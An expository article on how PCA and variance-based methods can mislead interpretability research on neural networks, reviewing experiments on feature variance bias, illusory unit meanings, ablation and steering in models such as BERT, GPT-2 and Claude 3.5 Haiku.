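In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several features of each input separately, so every feature played the same role. In the simplest experiment, an MLP with four hidden layers received a list of bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The remaining bits were noise. By the end of training, the network output both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

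In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature by using linear regression to predict each unit's activity from the feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature.

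If one feature has a tenth of another's variance, its two groups of inputs are about a third as far apart (1/√10). The output unit can make up for this with larger weights. In a test of the same network, Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activity along each feature's direction. Each push could flip that feature's answer on every input without affecting the other answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

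The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. A component that grows during training may therefore have little to do with what the network is learning at the time.

The same kind of imbalance appeared in other networks, though not always in the same direction:

| Network | Features | What took up more variance |
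|---|---|---|
| MLP | Present in 50% or in 10% of the examples | The more common features |
| Transformer, just before its output | Patterns in strings of letters | Simpler patterns, and those it reported earlier |
| Image network without skip connections | Colour, texture and shape | Colour, the easiest |
| ResNet-18 | Colour, texture and shape | Shape, the hardest |

Learning order explains part of the MLP's imbalance. Training on the hard feature first reduced but didn't eliminate it. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted activity related to any pattern of its four bits, but that correction requires knowing the features in advance.

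Looking only at the small components doesn't solve the problem either. The MLP's last hidden layer has 64 units but feeds only two outputs, so at most two directions in it can affect the answers, and the rest are irrelevant whether their variance is large or small. The ResNet result, along with some MLPs trained with Adam and dropout that slightly favoured the hard feature, also shows that complex features are not always in the small components.

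In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, because the differences in variance are real and affect, for example, how large a push it takes to change an answer. They accept much of this but reply that the conclusions people draw from the activity are still biased. When they compared networks by the similarities between each network's responses to different inputs, a network trained on both features looked very much like one trained on the easy feature alone.

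It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary networks, because the experiments deliberately made the features equally important. In a study of ImageNet networks, which the 2024 paper cites, Fel and colleagues found that simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still mattered. Variance and importance may go together more often in such networks than in the bit experiment.

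### Components fitted to one dataset

Researchers often name a direction by reading the inputs that lie farthest along it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model with 768 units in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

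Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those made up of random sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Since random directions showed patterns about as often as units did, a clear theme at the end of an axis is poor evidence that the model uses that axis.

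Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together, so the far end of almost any direction has a few that resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction ends in a different cluster in each. Some directions did keep a consistent meaning across all four collections, with certain words becoming steadily more or less common along the same unit.

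They did not test principal components, which have the further problem that PCA computes new directions for each dataset, whereas unit 221 is the same unit in all of them.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether components fitted to familiar data still describe a model on new data. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention. Each position has a list of numbers called a query, each earlier position has one called a key, and the model attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

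The researchers projected the queries and keys of the second layer onto their leading directions, which they found with a close relative of PCA. A simplified model that kept only four of these directions made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Even with eight directions, it failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled. The leading directions recorded coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which is often enough for familiar strings.

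Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when Friedman and colleagues tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for an attention head that seemed to be an induction head. Reducing its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Java code with more deeply nested brackets than in training showed no clear gap.

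Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The directions came from 1,000 training sequences, so fitting them to more varied data might help. But the model may also rely on low-variance features that matter only in harder cases, and more varied data would not necessarily bring those into the leading components.

### Removing a component

A more direct test is to change the activity along a component and measure what happens to the output. Let h be the hidden activity for one input, μ the average activity, and d the component's direction, with length 1. To remove the component, one replaces h with

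h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d,

and lets the later layers run as usual. This sets the coordinate along d to its average and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. One can also add a multiple of d, which is called steering.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of components that passes this kind of test. The researchers studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activity in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance, and the averages lay along a twisting curve. The curve alone is weak evidence, because PCA tends to produce waves from anything that changes smoothly.

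Removing the leading components greatly affected the loss only when the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, changing only those six dimensions, the model broke the line in a different place. However, the 95% describes differences between averages. Averaging had already removed most of the activity unrelated to the count, so these six directions may not be among the largest in the model's ordinary activity.

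Ordinary activity gave a very different result in GPT-2, an older language model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the leading components in the model's middle layers and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss. The third column below, which is not in the paper, shows how far this projection typically moves the activity, as a percentage of the activity's typical distance from its mean.

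| Components kept | Variance kept | Distance moved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 0% | 47 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 3% | 145 |
| 64 | About 99% | 10% | 524 |
| 8 | About 95% | 22% | 3,441 |

The largest components aren't enough to run the model, but they could still be important. Testing that would require removing them and keeping the rest. Salfati also added equally strong noise along each component and found that the model was about equally sensitive to all of them. The paper defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if the sensitivities are equal, importance is proportional to variance, which is the assumption that the paper's title rejects.

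Whether a network uses a particular kind of component can depend on the layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran PCA on the activity of Qwen 3.5-2B, a 24-layer model, for English and Chinese sentences. At each layer, Srivastav chose the one of the first 150 components that best separated the two languages. Pushing the activity along this component at layer 18 turned English output into text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for an equally large push in a random direction. When the model was writing in Chinese, removing the component at layer 24 reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. Removing it in the early and middle layers changed little, although PCA could find a language component there too.

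A large component can also have a real but superficial effect. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example in LLaMA-7B-Chat. Without the top component at the twelfth layer, the model answers directly and drops its usual format. The second and third components are more involved in drawing a conclusion from the reasoning.

### How a removal can mislead

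A network may still use a component even if removing it has no effect. Later layers can restore the same information, which may be why Srivastav's early removals had so little effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model. In two tests of 50 questions each, this reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 in one and from 23 to 5 in the other.

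Two components can also cancel each other's effects. If one adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone would. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a model's weights into parts, therefore sets a stricter standard that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts should ideally leave the output unchanged.

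When removing a direction does have an effect, the cause may be another feature that shares that direction. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found by PCA may also carry many other features. They consider this less likely for the character count because the directions that represent it are active at almost every token.

The replacement value matters as well. Suppose a unit always outputs 0.5. It carries no information about the input, but setting it to 0 acts like changing the biases in the next layer and can change every answer. Setting it to its average, which is also 0.5, changes nothing.

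Random directions are a weaker control for removal than for steering. In a layer with 768 units, a random direction accounts for 0.13% of the variance on average, while PC1 may account for more than half. Removing PC1 therefore disturbs the activity far more, whatever PC1 represents. Srivastav's steering test avoids this problem by pushing equally far along PC1 and the random direction. Gurnee and colleagues have a different safeguard, which is that the harm fell mainly on predictions of line breaks, whereas a general disturbance should have harmed all predictions.

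Strong steering can appear to work while breaking the model. When Srivastav steered the model strongly towards Chinese on 200 science questions, every response contained Chinese reasoning but none contained a valid answer. With moderate steering, accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 92% without steering. Strong steering can also mask the effects of other features that normally contribute to the same behaviour, making the tested direction look like the only cause.

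*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns of another illusion that can arise when researchers change activity within a subspace. For example, suppose unit C varies with a feature but has no outgoing connection, while unit D has an outgoing connection but is always 0. Changing activity along a direction that combines C and D changes the output through D, although the network never uses D in practice. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition, and that the paper's practical examples result from how the method was trained and evaluated. Principal components avoid the simplest form of the problem, because a unit that never varies has an entry of 0 in every component with nonzero variance.

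Researchers often use PCA to choose which directions to test, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. A causal check can confirm that those directions matter, but even with better controls it can't detect features that PCA missed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from the behaviour and looking for anything the known directions fail to explain. In the bit experiment, this would quickly show that the first two components can't account for the network's answers about the hard feature.

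### What PCA does well

PCA gives the same components every time it is run on the same data, apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues are equal. t-SNE and UMAP maps can change with the starting layout. PCA also takes little computation, and its components are directions in the network's activity, so researchers can remove them or shift the activity along them. A position on a t-SNE map does not correspond to any such direction.

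Choosing directions by size can work better than choosing them by meaning. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to over 70%, and the circles on which the model represented numbers became cleaner. But when they copied only the cleaner circles into the original model, its accuracy rose to just 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activity differed most.

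PCA can also find strong structure that nobody has labelled. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three language models play 275 roles, averaged the activity for each role and ran PCA on the averages. In all three models, PC1 ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The models' default assistant character, which was left out of the PCA, lay close to one end.

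Lu and colleagues then computed a second direction by subtracting the average role from the default assistant. It was similar to PC1 and changed the models' behaviour equally well. The later components were less similar between models, and PC3 in one model was almost perpendicular to PC3 in the other two. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for work on other models, because PC1 may not be the same axis in those models.
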